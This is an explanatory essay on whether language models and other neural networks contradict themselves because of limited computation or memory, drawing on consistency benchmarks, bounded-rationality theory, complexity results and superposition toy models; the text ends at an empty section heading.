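# Do neural networks become inconsistent to save computation or memory?

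## What counts as inconsistency, and which resources can run short

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that had further training in how to answer people. These models contradict themselves fairly often. One explanation is that a model has limited storage and processing, consistent answers use more of both, and a model that is short of either gives answers that don't fit together. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "contradict" and "short" mean, and people use both words loosely.

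### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole short words and sometimes pieces of longer ones. To produce a new token, the computer runs the input through the network's layers once, which is called a forward pass, and gets a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass has the same number of sequential steps for "what is 2 + 2" as for a hard logic puzzle.

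Training sets the parameters. An algorithm feeds the network text, compares its predictions with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce a score called the training loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, 0.5 gives about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. This formula doesn't compare the answer to one question with the answer to another, so a contradiction raises the loss only if one of the conflicting answers is a bad prediction of the training text.

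Chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer, including working, checks and false starts. Each token takes another forward pass, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens gets about 1,000 extra passes before it answers, and each pass can use the text already written. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, and the user or operator can often set a limit on their length, called the reasoning budget.

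### Four ways to disagree with oneself

Researchers have not settled on a definition of consistency. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found definitions that cover very different aspects of model behaviour and sometimes contradict each other. A workable definition is agreement among a model's outputs. That agreement can fail in at least four places.

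Repetition is the simplest. Someone asks a model whether a certain mushroom is edible and gets a yes, then opens a new window, asks in exactly the same words, and gets a no. Part of the cause is mundane, since the software usually picks tokens with some randomness, and a setting, the temperature, controls how much. Novikova and colleagues warn that tests at high temperature can inflate inconsistency, because they force out tokens that the model would normally avoid. (Some researchers keep the word "incoherence" for the share of a model's error that varies from run to run, which is a narrower quantity.)

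A model is also inconsistent if its answer changes when a question is paraphrased. For example, it might answer yes to "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and no to "Based on established facts, is the statement 'cats are mammals' accurate?" Both questions come from CRTBench, a test that Gu and Chen (2026) present in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. It has 350 families of five questions each: a base question and four reformulations. When the only change was a rewording, such as a switch to the passive voice, every model they tested in April 2026 got both versions right in at least 94% of families.

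Logically related questions are harder. Anyone who agrees that cats are mammals should also say yes to "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, got both members of such double-negation pairs right 84.6% of the time when it ran without reasoning. It scored 72.4% on contrapositives, where "if it is raining, the ground is wet" becomes "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", compared with 98.7% on simple rewording. Answers can also conflict when the questions are not reformulations of each other. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, had models compare points on a line and reason about family trees. A model can put A left of B, B left of C and C left of A, and each answer is plausible alone, but all three cannot be true. All the smaller models were highly inconsistent, and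 even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, two strong reasoning models of the time, were not fully consistent.

A single response can also contradict itself. For example, a model may work out in its chain of thought that a parcel weighs 12 kg and that the limit is 10 kg, then answer that the parcel is within the limit. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) calls this self-contradictory reasoning and warns that models used to grade written work will keep approving flawed explanations if they miss such mismatches. Unfaithful reasoning is a different problem, in which the written steps may support the answer but don't describe the process that produced it.

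All four kinds of inconsistency differ from error. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time, in every phrasing, is consistent but wrong. However, if a question has only one right answer and two replies conflict, at least one of them is wrong. Published definitions tend to blur the distinction between inconsistency and error. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, requires a logically consistent model not to contradict itself, logical rules or a knowledge base, and the knowledge base requirement makes factual correctness part of consistency.

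Gu and Chen's main score, "family consistency", has the same problem, since it counts a family only when all five answers are correct. A model that replied "Cannot be determined" five times would agree with itself and still fail, so the score alone can't show whether a model gave conflicting answers. GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning effort, gave that reply to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some", wrongly every time, and failed 40 of the 50 families in that category. Each failed family contained at least one such reply, so at most 19 can have consisted entirely of them, and at least 21 mixed "Cannot be determined" with a definite answer.

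Some inconsistency is also justified. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue in *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* that models may depart from moral consistency when they have recognisable moral or contextual reasons and make those reasons transparent.

### What can run short

Five resources matter for language models.

- Parameters store what the network has learned. Their number limits its capacity, the amount of information that it can hold, which researchers usually count in bits.
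- Sequential steps in a forward pass are limited by the number of layers. A problem that needs more consecutive steps than the network has layers won't fit into one pass, unless the network has some shortcut.
- Reasoning tokens provide further steps, but each one takes time and money, so operators cap them.
- Context memory holds intermediate results for the text that the model is working on. It grows with the length of a conversation or document, and operators limit or compress it.
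- Numerical precision is the number of bits that the computer spends on each number. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, at the price of coarser rounding.

These resources can partly substitute for one another, which makes it hard to show that a shortage of any one of them caused an inconsistency. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained over a thousand small image-recognition networks under different resource pressures. Wide networks with few layers could match narrow ones with many layers, and extra processing time could make up for smaller size. So an experiment that removes parameters without limiting the reasoning budget may find very little effect, because the model can compensate by reasoning for longer.

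### Putting a price on processing

The idea that limits on computation belong in the definition of good reasoning goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected to "economic man", who has ample knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to compute his best option. Simon proposed treating limited computing capacity as a fixed fact of a decision, like an animal's top running speed. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game of chess allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but that a player looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one could get by with examining fewer than 100. The term "bounded rationality" dates from 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Researchers in artificial intelligence later made the idea precise, and Lieder and Griffiths, in *Resource-rational analysis*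 (2020), turned it into a method for psychology, which looks for the way of thinking that maximises the expected value of the result minus an expected penalty for the computation and time it uses. On their account, people don't have to solve that problem in their heads, because evolution, development and learning have mostly solved it beforehand. For a neural network, the counterpart of these processes is training. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) applies the approach to the extra tokens that language models generate when answering.

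An example from the statistician Leonard Savage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, ties the cost of thinking directly to consistency. Someone has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, so full consistency would mean computing it, and that is a waste if the computation costs more than the prize. (Keeping a large set of beliefs consistent can cost vastly more than one digit.) The trade fits on one line:

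minimise L(s) + λ · R(s)

Here s is a candidate solution, meaning one setting of the network's parameters together with the amount of processing it uses. L(s) is its loss, R(s) is the amount of the scarce resource it uses, and the weight λ (lambda) is how much extra loss is worth accepting to save one unit of that resource. The preferred solution is the one with the lowest total, L(s) + λR(s). Suppose a quick solution has a loss of 0.30 and uses 10 units, while a careful one has a loss of 0.25 and uses 20. When λ is 0.002, the careful solution has the lower total, 0.29 compared with 0.32. When λ is 0.01, the quick solution has the lower total, 0.40 compared with 0.45, and if it is quick because it guesses at double negations, then the preferred solution is an inconsistent one.

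Butkus and colleagues trained their networks with this kind of formula, using separate penalties for breadth (channels per layer), depth (layers) and time (repeated processing steps). Raising a penalty made the networks use less of that resource. When processing time could vary from image to image, the networks used more of it on partly hidden objects, although their training had included no such images. The experiment measured accuracy, so it is evidence about how the penalties work but doesn't show whether they make networks inconsistent.

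Language models mostly face hard limits, such as a fixed number of parameters and layers, rather than an explicit penalty on resource use. The formula still helps, because a limit that binds acts roughly like a penalty just large enough to keep R(s) within it. A bigger caution is that if the loss L(s) has no term for contradictions, a solution can be inconsistent without saving anything, because training never penalised the inconsistency. A contradiction in a model's output is therefore weak evidence that the model is saving computation or memory until someone shows how much the consistent alternative would have needed.

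### Three claims that need different evidence

"Models become inconsistent to save computation" can mean at least three things.

The shortage claim is that cutting a resource makes a network's outputs less consistent. Researchers can check this with a dose-response test, which varies one resource over several levels, holds the rest fixed, and measures consistency at each level. According to an early artificial-intelligence paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (online since 2013), a well-designed system's performance should decline smoothly as the resource shrinks ("graceful degradation"), and the system should be fully rational when the resource is complete.

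Results from real models fit the shortage claim less neatly. Gu and Chen compared two levels of reasoning effort, none and high. GPT-5.4-mini went from 60.3% to 85.4% family consistency, which looks like what the claim predicts. The larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% because its score on nested negations rose from 50% to 94% while its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. Oddly, an instruction to think step by step changed GPT-5.4-mini's consistency by only 1.4 points. The instruction may have produced too little extra reasoning, or the effort setting may change more than the amount of text. Comparing only two effort levels can't show which explanation is right.

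*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) uses a better control. When models had to understand a sentence and do arithmetic at once, several relied more on plausibility and less on grammar. This shift was larger than when the prompt contained the same arithmetic expressions only as noise, so longer, messier input can't be the whole explanation. We can still only infer what ran short inside the models, and the study measured misreading, which is related to inconsistency but not the same.

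The optimum claim is that under a fixed resource limit, the best achievable solution gives some inconsistent or wrong outputs. A trained network's failures do not establish this, since training may have missed a better solution that fits the same limit. The relevant standard is bounded optimality. Lieder and Griffiths define a program as bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. Showing that a solution meets this standard requires a proof or a comparison of every solution that fits the limit. Such proofs exist for simple decision problems. For example, taking the first option that is good enough ("satisficing"), with a standard that adapts, is bounded-optimal in certain cases where gathering information uses up resources. Nobody can check every setting of a billion parameters, so for neural networks the claim is most likely to be established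 with mathematics and toy models.

The selection claim is that a trained model does less processing than it could and is less consistent as a result. The model need not have decided this; training may have favoured short processing. Evidence for the claim must show that the model left spare resources unused and that using them would have made its answers more consistent. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains a measure from resource-rational analysis called the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of deliberating. Stopping early is sensible where more thinking would improve nothing, and on GPT-5.4's "all" and "some" questions more thinking made the results much worse. If an operator caps the reasoning budget and the answers start to conflict, that counts as a shortage, whatever the model would have done without the cap.

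## The cost of keeping many beliefs coherent

Savage's bettor had to compute only one digit of π. Someone with thousands of beliefs has much more to check, because any belief might conflict with another, or with several others taken together. The size of this task is the main theoretical reason to expect a limited system to contradict itself. Coherence means consistency across a whole set of answers. Yes-or-no answers are coherent if they could all be true at once, and probabilities are coherent if they jointly obey the rules of probability.

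### How the work grows

Comparing n claims two at a time takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 45 for ten claims and 4,950 for a hundred, which a computer can do easily. But comparing pairs can miss a contradiction. For example, any three of these claims can be true together, but all four can't: Ann or Bob has the key; if Ann has it, the door is unlocked; if Bob has it, the door is unlocked; the door is locked.

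Checking a truth table reveals every such conflict. The table lists each combination of true and false for the basic statements, and the claims are coherent if at least one row makes all the claims true. The example about the key has three basic statements (Ann has the key, Bob has the key, the door is unlocked), so its table has 2³ = 8 rows, and none of them makes all the claims true. With n basic statements, the table has 2ⁿ rows, which is 1,024 for ten statements and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

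In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak illustrated this growth with an imaginary computer that checks one row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it ran for twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe, it could not finish the table for a belief system with only 138 logically independent propositions. It would check roughly 10⁴¹ rows, and the table has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

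### Why there is no known shortcut

Cherniak's example uses truth tables, which are slow, so a better method might still be fast enough. The underlying task, called satisfiability, is to decide whether a set of claims built from basic statements with "and", "or" and "not" can all be true together. If someone proposes which basic statements are true and which are false, it is quick to check whether that makes every claim true. Problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check, even if solutions are hard to find, form a class called NP.

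Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a program can quickly translate any problem in NP into a satisfiability problem. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore also quickly solve thousands of other problems in scheduling, routing and design. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it. Fast methods do exist when each claim links at most two basic statements, as in the key example, but the problem becomes NP-complete when claims can link three.

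Checking whether probabilities are coherent is also hard. Suppose three candidates compete for one post and a forecaster gives each a 40% chance. Any two of these forecasts are coherent together because they add up to 80%, but all three add up to 120%. A set of probabilities is coherent if some weighting of the possible worlds (the rows of the truth table) reproduces every stated probability. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that deciding whether such a weighting exists is NP-complete too. The problem is at least as hard as ordinary satisfiability, which is the case where every stated probability is 1. It is in NP because, if any weighting works for m stated probabilities, then one works that uses at most m + 1 worlds, and that is short enough to check.

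A belief network stores a probability table for each variable, given the few other variables that directly influence it. For 30 yes-or-no variables, a full list of probabilities would need over a billion numbers. If each variable has at most three direct influences, the network needs at most 240. These small tables always define one coherent set of probabilities. However, Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating the exact probability of a single variable is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. His proof builds networks in which a certain variable has a probability above zero only if a given satisfiability problem has a solution. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that guaranteeing even an approximate answer is NP-hard when the probability is conditional on evidence. So a system can store coherent beliefs and still lack the computation to work out the probabilities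 they imply.

### What a limited reasoner can promise

If a limited reasoner can't be fully coherent, it might still be able to meet a weaker standard. Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply one, because it doesn't allow for reasoners who are still working out what follows from what they know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

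Their alternative treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so at a probability of 50%, anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs day after day. The traders are all the strategies computable in polynomial time, meaning that the time available on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, a market that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents loses 50 cents a day to a trader who buys one share daily.

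Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices on statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two statements is true, but no proof of either. A trader who buys ten shares of one at 20 cents each and ten of the other at 30 cents each pays $5 for shares worth at least $10 in total.

A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one exists and gave an algorithm for it. As the number of days goes to infinity, its probabilities converge and become fully coherent. Theorems get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and a statement never ends up less probable than something that implies it. The main idea of the proof is that if a gap between two related prices never closed, some trader could collect a small profit from it every day. A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can prove the individual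 cases. If a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor learns to expect this for each new input long before anyone could finish running the program. For far-off digits of π, it learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10%, provided that the digits are hard to predict.

The guarantee at any particular time is much weaker. Someone could replace the prices on the first million days with nonsense, such as 90% for a claim and 90% for its negation, and still have a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days can't give a trader unlimited profit. No general method can calculate how long the prices will take to become reasonable. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same result, presents it as a partial solution. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the algorithm is impractical and uses its resources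 inefficiently.

Logical induction shows that a reasoner can hold contradictory beliefs for a time and still be sensible, because it is learning to remove the contradictions that a strategy requiring little computation could keep exploiting. But the criterion doesn't penalize the reasoner for using more computation, so it can't be used to determine whether tolerating a contradiction is ever the better use of limited resources.

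### Coherence on its own is cheap

The hardness results are about the worst case. Satisfiability software routinely solves chip-verification problems with many thousands of basic statements, because real problems tend to have structure that the software can use. Cherniak's example has a similar weakness. A person with 138 unrelated beliefs, about grass, Napoleon and the price of milk, doesn't need a truth table to check them, because unrelated beliefs can't conflict.

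There is a more basic objection. Imagine an answerer that settles on one imaginary world and reads every answer off it. For 100 basic statements, it tosses a coin for each and stores the results, which takes 100 bits. Asked whether the first statement is true and the second false, it looks up both. All of its answers describe the same world, so they never conflict, and each takes only as long as reading the question. The checker in Cherniak's example starts from a pile of claims and searches for a world that fits them. The answerer starts from a world, so it has nothing to search for. (The trick doesn't work everywhere. In arithmetic, it follows from Gödel's work that no program can answer every yes-or-no question without contradicting itself or the usual axioms.)

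But the answerer is wrong about half the time. Accuracy without coherence can also take little computation, because a system can answer each question from the most directly relevant evidence and ignore the rest. Being both coherent and accurate takes much more. For example, news about inflation should change the forecasts for inflation, interest rates, house prices and the next election by amounts that are consistent with each other. Cooper's theorem is about this kind of updating.

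Real models also seem more consistent when a simple rule is enough. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, then altered each suspect's criminal record in ten ways. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The same model was inconsistent far more often on forecasting questions. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the criminal records have so few features that the model can apply a simple and mostly consistent rule, though that rule may not be legally correct.

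### What incoherent forecasts cost

Forecasting is a convenient place to measure coherence because the answers are numbers and probability theory fixes how they must relate. Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 0.6 and "not A" a probability of 0.5. A bettor who treats these as fair prices will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A happens and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor spends $1.10 to get $1 back and loses 10 cents whatever happens. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would lose money by selling both tickets instead.

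The contradiction also makes forecasts less accurate, which matters even for a chatbot that never places bets. Forecasters often measure error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. If A happens, forecasts of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A have squared errors of 0.16 and 0.25, which add up to 0.41. The coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45 would have a total of 0.405. If A doesn't happen, the totals are 0.61 and 0.605, so the coherent pair has the lower error either way. A theorem that goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a better Brier score whatever happens. Finding that set takes a line of arithmetic for two forecasts, but the hardness results can apply when there are thousands of interlocking ones.

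Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. The models wrote out their reasoning, and the researchers took the median of several runs. For each of four consistency checks, they scored violations from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

| Check | What coherence requires | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
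| Negation | P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Every wording gets the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts follow a necessary trend, e.g. the 100-metre record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrasing violations. The negation threshold is lenient: a model that gives a statement a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5 scores only 0.1 and passes. The threshold for Bayes' rule is much stricter than it looks. The score is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of 0.04 is already at the limit. Some of GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule must come from this choice, and the failure rates for the four checks aren't comparable.

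Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put ten checks on a common scale. Their arbitrage metric is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The imaginary market maker moves its prices as the trader buys, so the profit is smaller than in the ticket example. For forecasts p for A and q for "not A", it is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

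With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 this comes to about 0.01, which is the threshold for failing a check. The metric gives contradictions a higher score when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. For example, the sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also off from 1 by 0.1, but that pair scores about 0.057. A second, "frequentist" metric tests whether a gap is too large to be explained by noise, where the expected noise is that of a forecaster that estimates each probability from 400 simulations of the world.

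OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks and 56% of paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting websites, as measured by the arbitrage metric. It failed 24% of the checks on "and", where the probability of two events together must lie within a range instead of matching one number. These rates aren't evidence of a decline from GPT-4's far lower failure rates in 2023, because the threshold here is stricter.

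Comparing o1-mini with gpt-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, is more informative, but the comparison is still rough because the two models differ in many ways. On questions drawn from news articles, o1-mini failed more negation checks (52% compared with 43%) and more paraphrase checks (53% compared with 27%), but fewer conditional probability checks (66% compared with 88%). So the extra reasoning was not accompanied by better consistency on every check.

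Coherence was also not consistently linked to accuracy in these tests. Across the forecasters, violations of the conditional-probability check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the website questions, so the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. On the news questions, the correlation for violations of the negation check was −0.36, so the more coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks and a check on how evidence should combine. By their own conditions, this forecaster passes seven of the ten checks and fails only those that involve a conditional probability or a split into "A, or else B without A", while the answerer with the imaginary world would pass all ten.

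### The price of repair

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a model's forecasts more coherent by using more computation. Their ArbitrageForecaster generates questions logically related to the original, gets the model's forecast for each, and adjusts the forecasts until they are consistent. Using all ten consistency checks would take 49 model calls per question.

Even that wouldn't make the forecasts fully coherent. Suppose the model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. The repaired forecast for the question averages the first two, giving about 0.55, and the repaired forecast for the paraphrase averages the last two, giving about 0.65, so the two still disagree. Repeating the repair on its own outputs narrows the gap, but r levels take 49ʳ calls. Paleka and colleagues estimated that with gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model, one level would cost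 about 2 cents per question and four levels about $2,500.

They therefore ran the repair only on a few checks. Four levels of repair on negation cut gpt-4o-mini's negation failures from 43% to 9%, but its failures on the "and" check rose from 20% to 65%. Its average violation across all ten checks also rose by half, and its Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Four rounds of repair with the evidence-combining check worked better, reducing the average violation from 0.030 to 0.017 and slightly improving the Brier score, to 0.173. Overall, they saw no reliable gain in accuracy or on checks that the repair didn't target.

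Coherence takes a lot of extra computation here, but that amount is specific to this method. The repair works from outside the model and calls it again for each related belief. A network that computed related forecasts from shared internal quantities could be coherent with much less computation. The accuracy was disappointing because averaging two estimates based on little information doesn't add any.

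All of these forecasters date from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates shouldn't be used as estimates for current models. Newer models did fairly well on rewordings and double negations in Gu and Chen's tests, but those questions have definite answers, and a model can handle them perfectly and still give probabilities that add up to 110%.

### Beliefs that never meet

People keep their beliefs partly coherent without anywhere near 49 consultations per question. One proposal is that they check for consistency only among the beliefs they have in mind at the same time. Sommer and Lombrozo tested this in two experiments in *Do Whales Have Hair?* (2025).

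In the first experiment, 500 participants each answered three related questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. The whale-hair question came first in half the design, when the relevant facts were probably not in mind, and last in the other half, just after the participant had recalled them. When it came first, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% when it came last. Participants then saw all their answers together and could change them. Of the 83 who did, about 70% changed an answer that was responsible for a contradiction.

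The second experiment, with 274 participants, addressed the objection that apparent contradictions may come from ambiguous wording. Someone who agrees that all ducks lay eggs and that male ducks don't may be reading "all ducks" as "all kinds of duck". Sommer and Lombrozo gave each participant one set of ambiguous questions and one like the whale set, always in the unhelpful order. The whale-type sets produced inconsistent answers 21.9% of the time, close to the earlier figure. Among participants who contradicted themselves on those sets, 42% blamed their own answers, compared with 8% on the ambiguous sets.

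Only the first experiment varied the order of the questions, so only it provides evidence that having beliefs in mind together makes them more consistent. The second is evidence that some of the contradictions were real, but it also suggests that many weren't, because 56% of those who contradicted themselves on the whale-type sets blamed their reading of the question. Only 8% of all participants in that experiment gave inconsistent answers, wanted to revise them, and blamed the answers themselves. Sommer and Lombrozo call this a highly conservative estimate.

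The paper cites Cherniak for the point that nobody can check all their beliefs, but his truth table can't explain why these participants failed, because three yes-or-no questions need only eight rows. The hard part was retrieving the two facts about mammals from everything else they knew when the whale question came up. That is a simpler and more ordinary bottleneck than NP-completeness, and explaining it doesn't require worst-case theory.

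Language-model forecasters face an extreme version of the unhelpful order, because researchers ask them each question separately. Fluri and colleagues tried something close to the helpful order by instructing GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and then answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so considering a question alongside its opposite made those two answers more consistent without improving consistency in general. They also told the models to convert each question to a standard wording and answer that. This brought no clear improvement, partly because the models didn't produce the same standard wording each time.

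### More search, fewer contradictions

Fluri and colleagues varied the amount of computation within one model while holding everything else fixed, which none of the forecasting tests did. They used Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The engine scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring it doesn't change the game, so the score should stay the same. At 400 search steps, the score changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of such positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

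Giving the engine eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The relation was close to a straight line on a log-log plot. If that line continued, cutting failures a hundredfold would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

This dose-response result is the strongest support for the shortage claim in this line of work, although it comes from chess and not from language. But a programmer could remove the rotation failures with almost no extra computation by having the engine turn every such board to a standard orientation before scoring it. The two scores would then always agree, though both might be wrong. Extra search makes the scores agree by bringing each of them closer to the truth, so the engine lacks the computation to score boards accurately, and its scores are inconsistent as a result.

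The optimum claim has less support. By de Finetti's theorem, an incoherent set of forecasts is never the most accurate available. Contradictions can be optimal only in a weaker sense, when every procedure that would produce better, coherent answers exceeds the resource limit. The hardness theorems make it likely that such situations exist, but nobody has shown that a particular forecaster is in one. As for the selection claim, these experiments don't test whether a model left computation unused.

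## Limited memory: overlapping features and invented facts

The chess engine's scores conflicted because it searched too little. A network can also have too little storage. In very small networks, researchers can calculate the best way to use that storage, and that way sometimes involves making errors.

### Five features in two dimensions

Each layer of a network passes on a list of m numbers, which is a point in a space with m dimensions. Networks seem to represent many features of their input, such as "this text is in French", as directions in that space. If two directions are at right angles, the network can read one feature without disturbing the other. But at most m directions can all be at right angles to each other. A network with more features than dimensions can drop some features or let their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

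Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a tiny network that faces this choice. It has to compress a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W holds one direction per feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far h points in each feature's direction. The biases b shift the results up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The loss is the sum, over all features, of the squared difference between the feature's true and reconstructed values, multiplied by the feature's importance.

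Suppose a network with two dimensions and zero biases has to reconstruct five equally important features, each either absent (0) or present (1). It could keep two features, at right angles, and drop the other three, or keep all five and point them at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. When only feature A is present, the pentagon network reconstructs A perfectly but outputs cos 72° ≈ 0.31 instead of 0 for each of A's two neighbours. For the two features on the far side, ReLU turns cos 144° ≈ −0.81 into 0. The total squared error is 2 × 0.31² ≈ 0.19. The network that keeps two features has an error of 0 if A is one of them and 1 if it isn't, which averages 0.6 over the five features.

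If all five features are present, the pentagon's directions add up to zero, so h and every output are zero. The error is then 5, compared with 3 for the network that keeps only two features. The table gives the average error for each number of present features.

| Features present | Keep two, drop three | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.07 |
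| 5 | 3.00 | 5.00 |

Whether overlap pays therefore depends on sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent. At a sparsity of 90%, an input has no features 59% of the time, one feature 33% of the time, and two or more only 8% of the time. At 0% it always has all five. (The table is a little unfair to the network that drops features, which could set each dropped feature's bias to that feature's average value. If it does, the pentagon wins only when each feature is present less than about a third of the time.)

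ReLU also reduces the error by setting the two outputs of −0.81 to zero. Without it, the pentagon's error for a single feature would rise from 0.19 to 1.5. A network without ReLU never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on five features of unequal importance, with values between 0 and 1. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

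The pentagon's errors are also a kind of inconsistency. Its output for A is 1 when A is present alone, 1.31 when a neighbour is also present, and 0.19 when one of the far features is also present, although A hasn't changed.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also tests whether training found the best arrangement by calculating the loss for an even smaller problem, two features in one dimension. The network can represent just one of the features, or represent both by pointing them in opposite directions. The arrangement with the lowest loss changes abruptly as sparsity and importance vary, and the trained networks changed in much the same way. This supports the claim that training finds the best arrangement in this small problem, although the calculation compared only the natural arrangements and not every possible weight matrix W. The paper also says it is very unclear what carries over to real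 networks.

### Overlap and the size of real models

Two random directions in a space with m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so errors from overlap should halve when a network's width (its number of dimensions) doubles. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that the loss fell in inverse proportion to width in toy networks that represented every feature with overlap. This held for a wide range of feature frequencies. In networks that represented only the most frequent features, the loss depended on the feature frequencies.

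They argue that overlap is an important reason for the scaling laws of language models, the predictable declines in loss as models grow. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that their fit to real models gave a loss proportional to width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would then leave 53% of the loss that depends on width, close to the predicted 50%.

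The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison treats tokens as features and examines overlap only in the part of the network that turns its final list of numbers into token probabilities. According to the review, this doesn't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The toy model also doesn't always predict an exponent of −1, because the exponent changes if feature frequencies fall off steeply enough. A more convincing test would change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether the amount of overlap predicts how the loss changes.

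### How many facts fit in a network

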